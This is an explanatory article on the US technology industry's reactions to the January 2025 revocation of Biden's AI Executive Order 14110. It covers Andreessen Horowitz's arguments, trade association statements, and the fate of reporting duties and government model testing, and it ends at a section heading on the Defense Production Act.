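# How the technology industry reacted to the revocation of Executive Order 14110

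## What was revoked in January 2025, and who in the industry had a stake

Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was President Joe Biden's main directive on AI. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to the White House. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue or revoke one without a vote in Congress. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to revoke Biden's order, saying it stifled innovation, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

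Views of the revocation varied across the technology industry. Some venture investors had publicly attacked the 2023 order, while several of the companies that reported to the government under it had worked closely with Biden's officials and now hoped to work with Trump's. Their stakes depended on what the order had already done by January 2025 and how much of it Trump could still undo.

### The 2023 order in outline

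Cameron Kerry, writing for Brookings, described the 2023 order as the longest in history, at 110 pages. Most of those pages concerned the government. Biden set out eight principles, among them safety, competition, workers' interests and privacy, and gave agencies tasks with deadlines of up to 270 days. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, to write guidelines for "red-teaming", which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its flaws. It also required the Energy Department to build tools for checking whether models could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Other tasks dealt with hiring, visas for foreign specialists, patents and discrimination in housing.

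Section 4.2 was different because it bound private companies. In it, Biden directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results, and to require owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. Developers did not need the government's permission to release a model.

Biden's officials mainly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to decide which models counted. This measure is convenient because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested what the model can do, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous the model is. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, and the Commerce Department could change it. Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president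 powers over industry for national defence. The department had long surveyed defence suppliers, but applying the Act to AI developers caused some controversy, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation noted.

Companies had already voluntarily promised some of what the order required. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made pledges that the White House published in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of that year, and Apple joined them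 in July 2024, according to Biden's White House (2024). The pledges came three months before the 2023 order and did not depend on it, so Trump's revocation removed the legal duty Biden had added but left the pledges in place.

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. By October 2024, the White House (2024) reported, the institute had begun testing major new models before release under agreements with two leading developers. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

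### 20 to 23 January 2025

Trump revoked the 2023 order on Monday 20 January. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it fifty-ninth of 78 items, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening paragraphs discuss diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but do not mention AI. Trump told two of his policy directors to review what agencies had done under the listed orders. He did not announce a replacement for the 2023 order.

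On Tuesday 21 January the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle (Sam Altman, Masayoshi Son and Larry Ellison) appeared with Trump at the White House to announce a data-centre venture called Stargate, as Just Security recounted. *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment* (PBS News, 2025) put the planned investment at up to $500 billion. Reporters also asked Trump about another of Biden's AI orders, signed a week earlier to speed up data-centre construction. He said he would keep it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. He replaced it with his own order in July 2025.

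Trump signed the replacement, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on Thursday 23 January. It takes up less than two pages of the Federal Register (2025) and places no duties on companies. Trump asked his advisers for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. He also ordered an immediate review of everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, with instructions to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "dominance" in AI. He gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies are run, 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI.

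That same day, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) listed the revocation of Biden's order among the things that "today's executive order" did, but Trump had revoked it three days earlier. The replacement order opens with a line about revoking "certain existing AI policies", but section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The editors of the U.S. Code attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14148, and within two weeks administration officials did too.

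The date of a company's comment helps show which order it was about. An executive who praised Trump's "executive order" after 23 January could have meant the new policy, the end of the old one, or both. A comment from 21 or 22 January can only have been about the repeal, because Trump had not yet issued a replacement. The executives who stood beside Trump on the 21st had come to announce a building project, so their presence is evidence of goodwill towards the administration, not of approval of either order.

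### What had finished and what stopped

Much of the 2023 order had been carried out by January 2025. In October 2024 the Biden White House reported that more than one hundred tasks had been completed, all on schedule. This was the administration's own assessment, but outsiders broadly agreed. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told reporters that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

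Revoking the order did not withdraw the guidance that agencies had already written under it. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance, that the finished reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies made an effort to replace them. Final regulations were even harder to undo, because an agency generally has to go through a new rulemaking to do so. The health department, for instance, had issued a rule setting transparency requirements for AI in certified health software.

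The reporting duties had no end date, because Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", but they ended with the order, as did the effort to make them permanent. On 9 September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). It had run a pilot survey earlier that year. Biden's officials never issued the final rule, and IAPP listed both the pending rulemaking and the submission of safety test results among the efforts that halted on 20 January.

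The revocation ended a reporting duty that companies had already begun to carry out. According to Biden's White House, by October 2024 developers had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they owned. These exchanges were confidential, and the public has learned little about how they worked.

The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, judged that the repeal "had little substantive impact" because the order's tasks were essentially complete. That seems right for the tasks it gave agencies, but less convincing for the reporting duties, the part of the order that bound AI developers directly.

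The revocation settled the question of mandatory reporting, at least for the time being, but companies could still try to influence most of the other policies. Two memoranda were under revision. One required agencies to put safeguards around any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and Kerry thought this guidance was perhaps the order's most consequential product. The other covered purchasing, which matters to any company that hopes to sell software to the federal government, the largest buyer in the American economy. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the review could lead Trump's officials to keep the policies that supported American leadership and remove the burdens, repeal everything and start again, or repeal everything without replacing it. The replacement order did not mention the AI Safety Institute.

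### Who in the industry had a stake

Venture investors buy shares in young companies and profit if those companies grow. The most important one here is Andreessen Horowitz, which uses the name "Little Tech" for start-ups and their policy interests, as opposed to those of large technology firms. Biden had aimed the reporting duties at the largest models, so most start-ups had nothing to report. The investors were concerned about the direction of regulation. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, warned in the summer of 2024 of "onerous regulations" that would hold America back while China pressed ahead. Some in this camp are accelerationists, who believe that AI should develop as fast as possible and that most rules on building it do harm. But start-ups also had something to lose, because one of Biden's eight principles committed the government to supporting small developers and to acting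 against dominant firms that used their control of chips, computing power or data to disadvantage competitors.

Trade associations represent some companies that build AI models and many more that sell or use software with AI in it. Common federal standards are useful to these members because companies don't have to invent their own tests and customers can check products against the standards. An association could welcome the end of mandatory reporting and still want NIST's guidance to remain in place.

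Large technology firms such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own the kind of computing clusters that Biden wanted reported under the 2023 order. Those that rent out computing power also faced a planned rule, under a separate legal authority, that would have made them tell the government when foreign customers used it to train large models. The firms stood to benefit from relief from these requirements, but Trump also controlled decisions that probably mattered more to them, including permits for data centres and the fate of Biden's pending limits on exports of AI chips to more than 100 countries. The Philadelphia Inquirer called the export limits Biden's "bigger conflict with the tech industry".

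Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The category overlaps with the large firms, since DeepMind belongs to Google. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) named Google and OpenAI as examples of the labs that faced reporting requirements, and for such labs the revocation lifted an actual obligation. It also put at risk two things they might value, which were official testing through the AI Safety Institute and help from government scientists, who know things about nuclear and biological weapons that a private lab cannot easily learn. A duty that applies to every developer can also help one that intends to test and disclose anyway, because less careful competitors then have to do the same.

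### The request for comments on the AI Action Plan

The fullest record of what these groups wanted comes from the weeks after the replacement order. On 6 February 2025 the government published the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), issued on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Anyone could submit one response of up to 15 pages by 15 March, on any AI policy topic from chips and energy to regulation, copyright and export controls. The White House (2025) released the responses in April. NITRD, the federal office that hosts them, gives the total as 10,068, after removing duplicates, in its *Comments Received in Response to* the request. An early summary by the law firm Mintz (2025) touched on two issues that had little to do with the 2023 order: the use of copyrighted material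 to train models, and federal preemption, meaning a national law that would override state AI laws.

These submissions are imperfect evidence of how companies viewed the revocation. Officials asked what the new plan should contain, not whether Trump had been right to cancel the old order, and they stated in the request that the order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate". A company that wanted a hearing had good reason to accept that claim or ignore it, so its silence about the 2023 order is weak evidence that it approved of the revocation. A request that went against the administration's position, such as one to keep government testing of models, is stronger evidence of a company's views because the company had less to gain by making it. The submissions were also unlikely to contain much about costs. Every respondent had to declare that its document held no proprietary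 or confidential information, which ruled out the internal figures that would show what reporting to the government had cost.

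## Venture investors who wanted the order gone

The investors' case against the 2023 order came mostly from one firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and a partner, Martin Casado, objected within days of Biden signing it. By July 2024 the founders were backing Trump, who had promised to repeal the order. Nearly all their recorded criticism of it predates January 2025.

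### The argument against the order

The firm argued that government should regulate how people use AI, not how developers build models. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a post on the firm's website, compared a model to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but does not dictate how hammers are made. Perault argued that existing laws on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade practices already covered most harmful uses of AI, and that prosecutors needed training more than new statutes. In Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), a representative of the firm called it a "bank shot" to slow model development in the hope of protecting consumers.

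This argument is persuasive for fraud or discrimination, where a court can find the offender and compensate the victim. It is weaker for the dangers that Biden's reporting duties addressed, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because a prosecution afterwards would not undo the harm. Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, proposed that officials make new rules only for "marginal risk", meaning danger that AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In December 2024 he thought discussion of such risks still rested on research questions and hypotheticals. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, he recalled, and far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. But someone could accept Casado's standard and still want the reports, because developers hold much of the evidence about marginal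 risk in the results of their own safety tests, and the reporting duties gave the government a way to see it.

The investors also disliked the use of training compute to decide who had to report. Casado listed "attempting to regulate math" among policies that he said had failed every time, alongside backdoors in phones and encryption. Horowitz said the threshold would be too difficult to enforce, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). The firm complained most often about competition. Compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to a company's size. Perault wrote that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance. But some start-ups have no lawyer, according to *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025). The investors therefore believed that rules on building models would protect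 the largest developers from competitors.

Most start-ups fell well below the reporting threshold, so the investors' argument depends on a prediction that the Commerce Department would lower it. Neither Perault's post nor the firm's recommendations name a start-up that had to file a report, but that doesn't settle whether small developers suffered in practice.

Another objection concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and adapt. Start-ups can build on these models without paying Google, OpenAI or Anthropic for access, but some officials feared that bad actors could build on them too. In the 2023 order, Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to study the risks and benefits of open models and recommend what to do. Critics saw the study as a first step towards restrictions. In *The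 Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, Le (2024) quoted Andrew Ng, a researcher who helped found Google's AI lab, who worried that exaggerated fears would produce "reporting and licensing requirements that crush open source". Le argued that the order defined the covered models vaguely and that small teams rarely have anyone to handle compliance. Three academic researchers, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, were less worried. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they called the order "good news on paper" but said much depended on the details.

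Andreessen also argued that openness makes software safer. In *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he said that hiding source code leaves its flaws in place, while publishing it lets more people find them. That is a good reply to worries about faults in the code, but the officials feared that someone would use a model that worked well to do harm.

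Finally, the investors warned that delay would hand the lead to China. Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan in July 2023 that he could have two very different conversations about AI with the same person in Washington, depending on whether China came up, Fortune (2023) reported. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it described as "on par" with OpenAI's technology, according to The Washington Times (2025). By March, Ramaswamy and colleagues were citing R1 as a sign that other countries could catch up if America did not put competitiveness first. R1 was good evidence of how close DeepSeek had come, but it did not show that the reporting duties had slowed any American developer.

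### From an open letter to an endorsement

Andreessen made parts of this case before Biden signed the order. In a podcast interview in the summer of 2023, he compared campaigners for AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition (Fortune, 2023). Some of Prohibition's supporters were "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol was evil, and others were "bootleggers", who stood to profit from a ban. He thought that self-interested companies had taken over a sincere cause to get rules that suited them. Economists call this regulatory capture, a term that Andreessen, Horowitz and Casado all used in 2024.

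The firm sent Biden an open letter on 3 November 2023, four days after he signed the order. The signers included Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Tobi Lütke of Shopify and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French open-model developer that a16z has also backed. They said the order could stifle innovation and asked to discuss rules that would leave room for open-source AI. Casado told reporters that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, according to the Press Herald. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic did not speak for most people in the industry. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, said governments "mustn't preemptively anoint winners".

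Their complaint about access had some basis. Le noted that Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and that a similar group made the July 2023 pledges. Horowitz accepted part of the blame, telling Axios in early 2024, after a week of meetings with lawmakers and White House officials, "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough in the first round." In the same interview, he called parts of the order, including its approach to open source, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

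Andreessen, the order's best-known critic among investors, was milder at the time. On 30 January 2024, three months after the signing, Cowen asked him for the best and worst of the order. Andreessen said the best thing was that Biden had not openly tried to kill AI. He called the order's direct commands "quite benign" and said that officials had discussed much worse. He was more troubled that Biden had encouraged about 15 agencies to take charge of AI "in undefined ways", which he expected to cause a long period of confusion.

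Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) repeated that worry in July in a manifesto, *The Little Tech Agenda*. They called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups and said that regulators were being given permission to use investigations and threats against AI, as they had against blockchain. They did not mention the 2023 order, but they attacked a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which they said would "absolutely kill" both start-ups and the venture capital industry. Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, calculated that the firm had given nearly $50 million to political action committees since announcing in December 2023 that it would start making donations. AI was one of several reasons for the firm's move into politics, and most of the money went to Fairshake, a committee for the cryptocurrency industry.

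Less than two weeks after the manifesto, the founders endorsed Trump on a podcast. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). They read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal the "dangerous executive order" on AI, and Horowitz replied, "That sounds like a good plan to me!", as quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. This was the founders' clearest approval of repeal, six months before it happened. Andreessen later gave at least $4.5 million to committees supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

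The contrast between Little Tech and the large firms was less sharp in practice than in the manifesto. On 1 November 2024, days before the election, Andreessen Horowitz's two founders and Microsoft's leaders, Satya Nadella and Brad Smith, published a joint statement, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which called for innovators "big and small" to work together. A year earlier, critics of the order had accused Microsoft and other companies of cynically embracing regulation to protect their lead. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in Elon Musk's xAI, which was not a small start-up.

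### Andreessen's account of his meetings with Biden officials

After Trump won, Andreessen gave a more alarming reason for supporting him. He told Bari Weiss of The Free Press, in which he and his wife had been small early investors, about meetings with Biden officials in May 2024. He called the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and said the officials had told him flatly not to fund AI start-ups (TechCrunch, 2024). He believed they wanted to control the technology and decide which companies would win.

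If Andreessen's account is right, some officials had in mind something far more drastic than Biden's 2023 order, which did not limit who could build AI or invest in it. The meetings would also explain why Andreessen, who had called the order's commands benign in January, later treated the election as a matter of survival for AI start-ups. But in that case his alarm was about what officials had told him, which can't be checked against the text of the order.

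The account rests on Marc Andreessen's memory, and he made it public seven months later, as a major donor to the winning side. TechCrunch pointed out that nobody knew who else was in the room or how they would recall the discussion, so the officials' version is missing. The nearest to a second witness is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had his own meetings with the administration. In TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*, he said he had not heard of any such plan. Altman was not neutral either, since OpenAI would have been an obvious candidate to benefit from the plan.

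The story resurfaced in March 2026, when the investor David Sacks, by then Trump's adviser on AI, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen's remarks. He added that Biden's AI staff had gone on to work for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media-monitoring group. Sacks was an ally of Andreessen and had not worked for Biden, so his reply does not independently confirm the story.

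### After 20 January 2025

The investors said surprisingly little about the revocation itself. In December 2024, Casado said he was "cautiously optimistic" about federal policy under Trump, according to Fortune (2024). When Trump revoked the order, reporters mostly reused old material. The Philadelphia Inquirer repeated Andreessen's warning from the previous summer about "onerous regulations". Crowdfund Insider's *President Trump Rescinds Biden Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* welcomed the repeal and retold the story of the horrifying meetings. Neither article included a new statement from Andreessen or Horowitz.

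Others applauded the revocation openly. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that the order "the AI doomers & decels worked so hard to put in place" was gone, and called its removal "a great move". "Decel" is accelerationist slang for someone who wants to slow AI down. The Washington Times quoted Gourley on 21 January, before the replacement order was issued, so he was praising the repeal, not the replacement.

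On the same day, Axios reported that a16z had made inroads with the new administration and might use a new executive order to pursue its agenda, including the freedom to offer and use open models. Perault published his post on 27 January. He mentioned a new president and a new Congress, but not the order Trump had revoked a week earlier or the one Trump had signed four days earlier. He addressed lawmakers in general, including those in state legislatures starting new sessions.

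The closest thing to a prompt assessment from venture investors came from DeepLearning.AI, an education company founded by Ng, who also runs a venture fund. In late January its newsletter published *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, which called training compute a poorly chosen measure of risk and concluded that the 2023 order had not helped innovation or safety. It also conceded that the AI Safety Institute had hampered progress less than some people had feared. The newsletter praised the new administration's focus on progress, so it welcomed the replacement order more than the repeal.

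The plainest criticism from a16z came in August 2025, when the firm introduced the podcast *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) with a reference to "executive orders that chilled innovation". The founders had been silent in January, probably because they had got what they wanted from Washington and had turned to other policy fights. Doubt about the repeal is an unlikely explanation, given what Horowitz had said in July 2024.

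The firm's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan fits that explanation. In their summary of it, Ramaswamy and colleagues did not mention the 2023 order. They first asked for the federal government to lead in regulating AI models, with states limited to policing harmful conduct within their borders. The firm had already fought a state bill, California's SB 1047, telling its sponsor in an August 2024 letter that it would hinder innovation and investment (a16z, 2024). Second, they repeated the firm's request that government regulate harms and not model development. They also wanted officials to make clear that copyright law lets developers train models on protected works.

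The firm's third request was for Trump to fund a National AI Competitiveness Institute, which would give start-ups and researchers computing power, data and tools for evaluating models. Biden's 2023 order, which the investors had wanted revoked in full, had called for something similar, a pilot programme to share computing power, data and models with researchers.

### Investors in office, and investors who disagreed

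By then some investors could influence policy from inside the administration. Trump had chosen Sacks, a co-founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures, as his "AI and crypto czar" by early December 2024, when Goldman (2024) considered in *OpenAI's nightmare* what the appointment could mean for Altman. In the replacement order, Trump assigned the AI Action Plan and the review of everything agencies had done under the 2023 order to the holders of three posts. Sacks had one of them, special adviser for AI and crypto, and another went to Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of the AI company Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, joined the White House as senior policy adviser on AI.

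Sacks, Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote the finished plan, according to Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) justified the revocation on the ground that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Andreessen had made a very similar argument to Cowen eighteen months earlier. Both arguments were mainly about the rules that might have followed the order.

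Sacks kept making the investors' argument in office. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", and the following month he discussed regulatory capture and open source on a16z's podcast (*David Sacks*, 2025). When Trump set up a voluntary pre-release review in June 2026, Ng thanked Sacks in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* and called the result a reasonable compromise.

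Other investors rejected this view of regulation, although their known objections were not responses to the revocation either. In late 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a group set up by General Catalyst and other venture firms, consulted the Commerce Department and published voluntary guidelines for AI start-ups. Andreessen publicly responded to the group's pledge with "Absolutely not", according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023). In 2025 Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, defended Anthropic against Sacks, calling it "one of the good guys". He said that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were also trying to deploy AI safely. Fortune (2025) noted that Greylock had invested in Anthropic, so Hoffman, like Andreessen, had a financial interest in the dispute.

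Andreessen Horowitz has since become more open to rules for developers. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm's nine-point plan for Congress, still puts punishing harmful uses first, but it also calls for protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and for a national standard for model transparency. Such a standard would probably require developers to disclose something about how they build or test their models, which was also the purpose of the reporting requirements in Biden's order.

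## Trade associations: from open applause to requests for continuity

The investors who had wanted the 2023 order gone said little when Trump revoked it, but the trade association NetChoice applauded at once. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Quartz. NetChoice's president, Steve DelBianco, said that by "repealing Biden's restrictive rules on energy production and AI development" Trump was steering America to remain dominant in technology. He was responding to the orders of Trump's first day, so NetChoice was praising the repeal itself. DelBianco paired AI with energy, though, and his colleague Robert Winterton wrote a longer passage in the same statement about Trump's order on free speech.

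The other large associations were more guarded. Several had welcomed Biden's order in 2023, and in 2025 they praised Trump's replacement order without mentioning the repeal. Their statements from October 2023 contradict the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025), which says the tech industry "always opposed Biden's attempts to control it".

### NetChoice and BSA

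NetChoice had opposed the order since Biden signed it. When it called the order an "AI red tape wishlist" in January 2025, it was repeating a phrase from its October 2023 press release, *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. In that release Carl Szabo, the association's general counsel, called the order "a back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy". He said that many regulations already governed AI and that Biden should have examined how to apply them before adding more. When Trump signed the replacement order, Axios' *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders* (2025) noted that companies had also been asking the government to focus on specific risks and work out how existing laws applied.

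Szabo also warned that officials could shut down any investment in AI on a whim. That is hard to reconcile with Biden's order, which did not require developers to ask for permission.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, took a calmer view. In the days between the revocation and the replacement order, Shaundra Watson told IAPP that finished work would probably stand, and her colleague Aaron Cooper told Axios that Trump should emphasise a national research and development strategy and build an AI workforce. Neither remark praised or criticised the repeal. On 23 January Cooper applauded the replacement order. He also asked for clear and consistent national rules, because federal agencies and the 50 states had produced "a myriad of regulations and proposals", according to BSA (2025).

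Cooper asked Trump for two things that BSA had praised Biden for. In October 2023, BSA (2023) said the order took "meaningful action" and recognised the need for investment in research and workforce training. BSA also liked the order's use of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks, in government purchasing. It had contributed to that framework. BSA wanted Congress to go further than Biden and suggested requiring organisations that develop or use high-risk AI to check their systems for bias. Goodloe (2023), testifying to a House committee for BSA that December, said Congress still needed to act despite the order.

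By January 2025, BSA's statement no longer included the suggestion about bias checks. BSA still wanted federal rules, but it now argued that having too many rules caused confusion, a reason the new administration was more likely to accept.

Some critics would not have welcomed Watson's prediction. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) warned software companies not to ignore guidance merely because it was voluntary. He told Congress that the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to follow a standard. Courts could also use NIST's testing standards to decide whether a company had been careless. Chilson's concern is reasonable,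 but BSA's members evidently thought common guidance was worth having.

### What the other associations said in 2023 and 2025

TechNet, a network of technology executives, praised Biden most warmly. Its president, Linda Moore, said the 2023 order "will strengthen America's AI leadership" and thanked Biden for his leadership. She expected the order to help train workers, open up AI research and strengthen cyber defences. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) gave the order what it called "top level support". But SIIA said the requirements on companies were "not well calibrated" to the risks, and it disliked Biden's push for the FTC to focus on competition in AI markets.

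The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, called the order a step towards a risk-based AI policy. Tom Quaadman, who ran its technology centre, liked the plans to attract skilled workers and speed up standards. In the Chamber's *AI EO Timeline* (2023), he also complained that short, overlapping deadlines would leave outsiders too little time to comment. The next day Biden's White House (2023) published a list of people who had "applauded" the order. It included Quaadman's sentence of appreciation but left out his complaints, which makes industry support look more complete than it was. The list also included, more unexpectedly, support from the head of the Open Source Security Foundation, at a time when investors were warning that the order would hurt open-source AI.

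When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule a year later, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) said it appreciated the department's efforts under Biden's order and asked for less frequent reports, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024).

In January 2025 Gary Shapiro, chief executive of the Consumer Technology Association, said that Trump's orders that week on AI and digital finance reflected what the association had "said for years" about American leadership. He did not mention the repeal. In the association's *America Must Lead on AI, Digital Financial Technologies* (2025), he asked for a "comprehensive and balanced" national framework, in line with principles the association had published in 2023. TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber are first known to have commented on Trump's new AI policy in a joint letter of 12 March 2025. The National Foreign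 Trade Council, or NFTC (2025), posted the letter, which it had signed with 13 other groups.

| Association | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | October 2023: called the order a "red tape wishlist" | January 2025: applauded the revocation |
| BSA | October 2023: welcomed the order, wanted legislation too | 23 January 2025: applauded the replacement order |
| Consumer Technology Association | 2023: published its own AI principles | 24 January 2025: welcomed that week's orders; signed the March letter |
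| TechNet | October 2023: welcomed the order | 12 March 2025: applauded the replacement order in the joint letter |
| SIIA | October 2023: broad support, with concerns about duties on companies | 12 March 2025: the same letter |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | October 2023: a useful step, with problems of substance and process | 12 March 2025: the same letter |
| CCIA | October 2024: appreciated the reporting effort, wanted fewer reports | 12 March 2025: the same letter |

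The Chamber was silent about the repeal, but in August 2025 it publicly applauded Trump for revoking Biden's order on competition, in *U.S. Chamber Applauds White House Revocation of Biden Order on Competition* (2025). Perhaps it cared less about the AI order, parts of which it had liked. Trump had also revoked the AI order along with dozens of others on his first day, which gave the Chamber less reason to issue a statement about it.

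These associations also share members. On the day Biden signed the order, Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) reported that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice, which attacked it as the wrong approach, and to groups that welcomed it. FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* named Google as a member of both NetChoice and SIIA, which gave the order qualified support.

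A large company may find this arrangement useful because one association can attack a policy while another stays on good terms with the officials in charge of it. There is no evidence that Google or anyone else planned it. Associations have their own staff and outlook, and they write for hundreds of members. Either way, NetChoice's applause in January 2025 is weak evidence of what Amazon, Google or Meta thought of the repeal.

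### The letter of 12 March 2025

The 14 associations wrote to Trump three days before the deadline for comments on the AI Action Plan. They represented manufacturers and exporters as well as technology companies. Some, such as the National Small Business Association and the start-up group Engine, spoke for small companies. NetChoice, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, another large technology association, did not sign.

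The signatories began by applauding the replacement order of 23 January, but did not mention Biden's order or its revocation. Most of the letter was about trade. They complained that the European Union's AI rules were "highly prescriptive" and might become a model for other countries, and that Brazil was working on its own rules. Some governments were restricting the movement of data across borders or forcing companies to disclose source code and algorithms. The associations wanted Trump to use trade talks and international bodies to oppose such measures, and said that success would increase America's annual surplus in digital trade, which was already nearly $300 billion.

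They also made a request that sounds more like Biden's policy, saying it would be "vital" for the government to "maintain a partnership with American companies on joint research and voluntary evaluations" of highly capable frontier models. Their stated aim was to ensure that foreign regulators accept models developed in America.

The argument starts with governments around the world paying more attention to what the most capable models could mean for national security. If American officials and developers study those risks together, they can turn what they learn into technical standards and promote them abroad. Foreign regulators that adopt the same standards can then use them to judge American models, so developers don't have to meet different requirements in every country. This does little for companies that sell only in the United States, but exporters could gain a lot, particularly if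 a credible evaluation at home makes foreign officials less likely to demand to see their code.

The signatories gave no example of a regulator that had accepted an American evaluation in this way. European officials, for instance, could find a voluntary American test useful and still insist on their own requirements. The commercial benefit was therefore plausible but unproven, and it depended on foreign governments trusting the American testers.

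The word "maintain" suggests that the associations wanted to keep something that already existed, most likely the AI Safety Institute's testing of new models. They did not name the institute, perhaps because Biden's officials had created it and the replacement order had left its future open. They also presented the tests as a way to sell American products and avoided arguing for AI safety for its own sake. That was probably the best way to persuade Trump's officials, but it makes it harder to tell how much the associations valued the tests for other reasons.

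The letter is good evidence that the associations could support the replacement order and still want to keep government testing. It is weaker evidence that they regretted the repeal, because they asked only for voluntary evaluations, while the 2023 order had imposed mandatory requirements on developers. The request also took up one sentence of a four-page letter.

The associations remained on good terms with the Trump administration. When the AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce applauded it in *U.S. Chamber Commends White House AI Action Plan* (2025), and TechNet said it was especially grateful for the administration's willingness to work with industry on best practices. The associations' preference for voluntary testing also lasted. CCIA (2026) welcomed the voluntary evaluation of frontier models in the June 2026 order.

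### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

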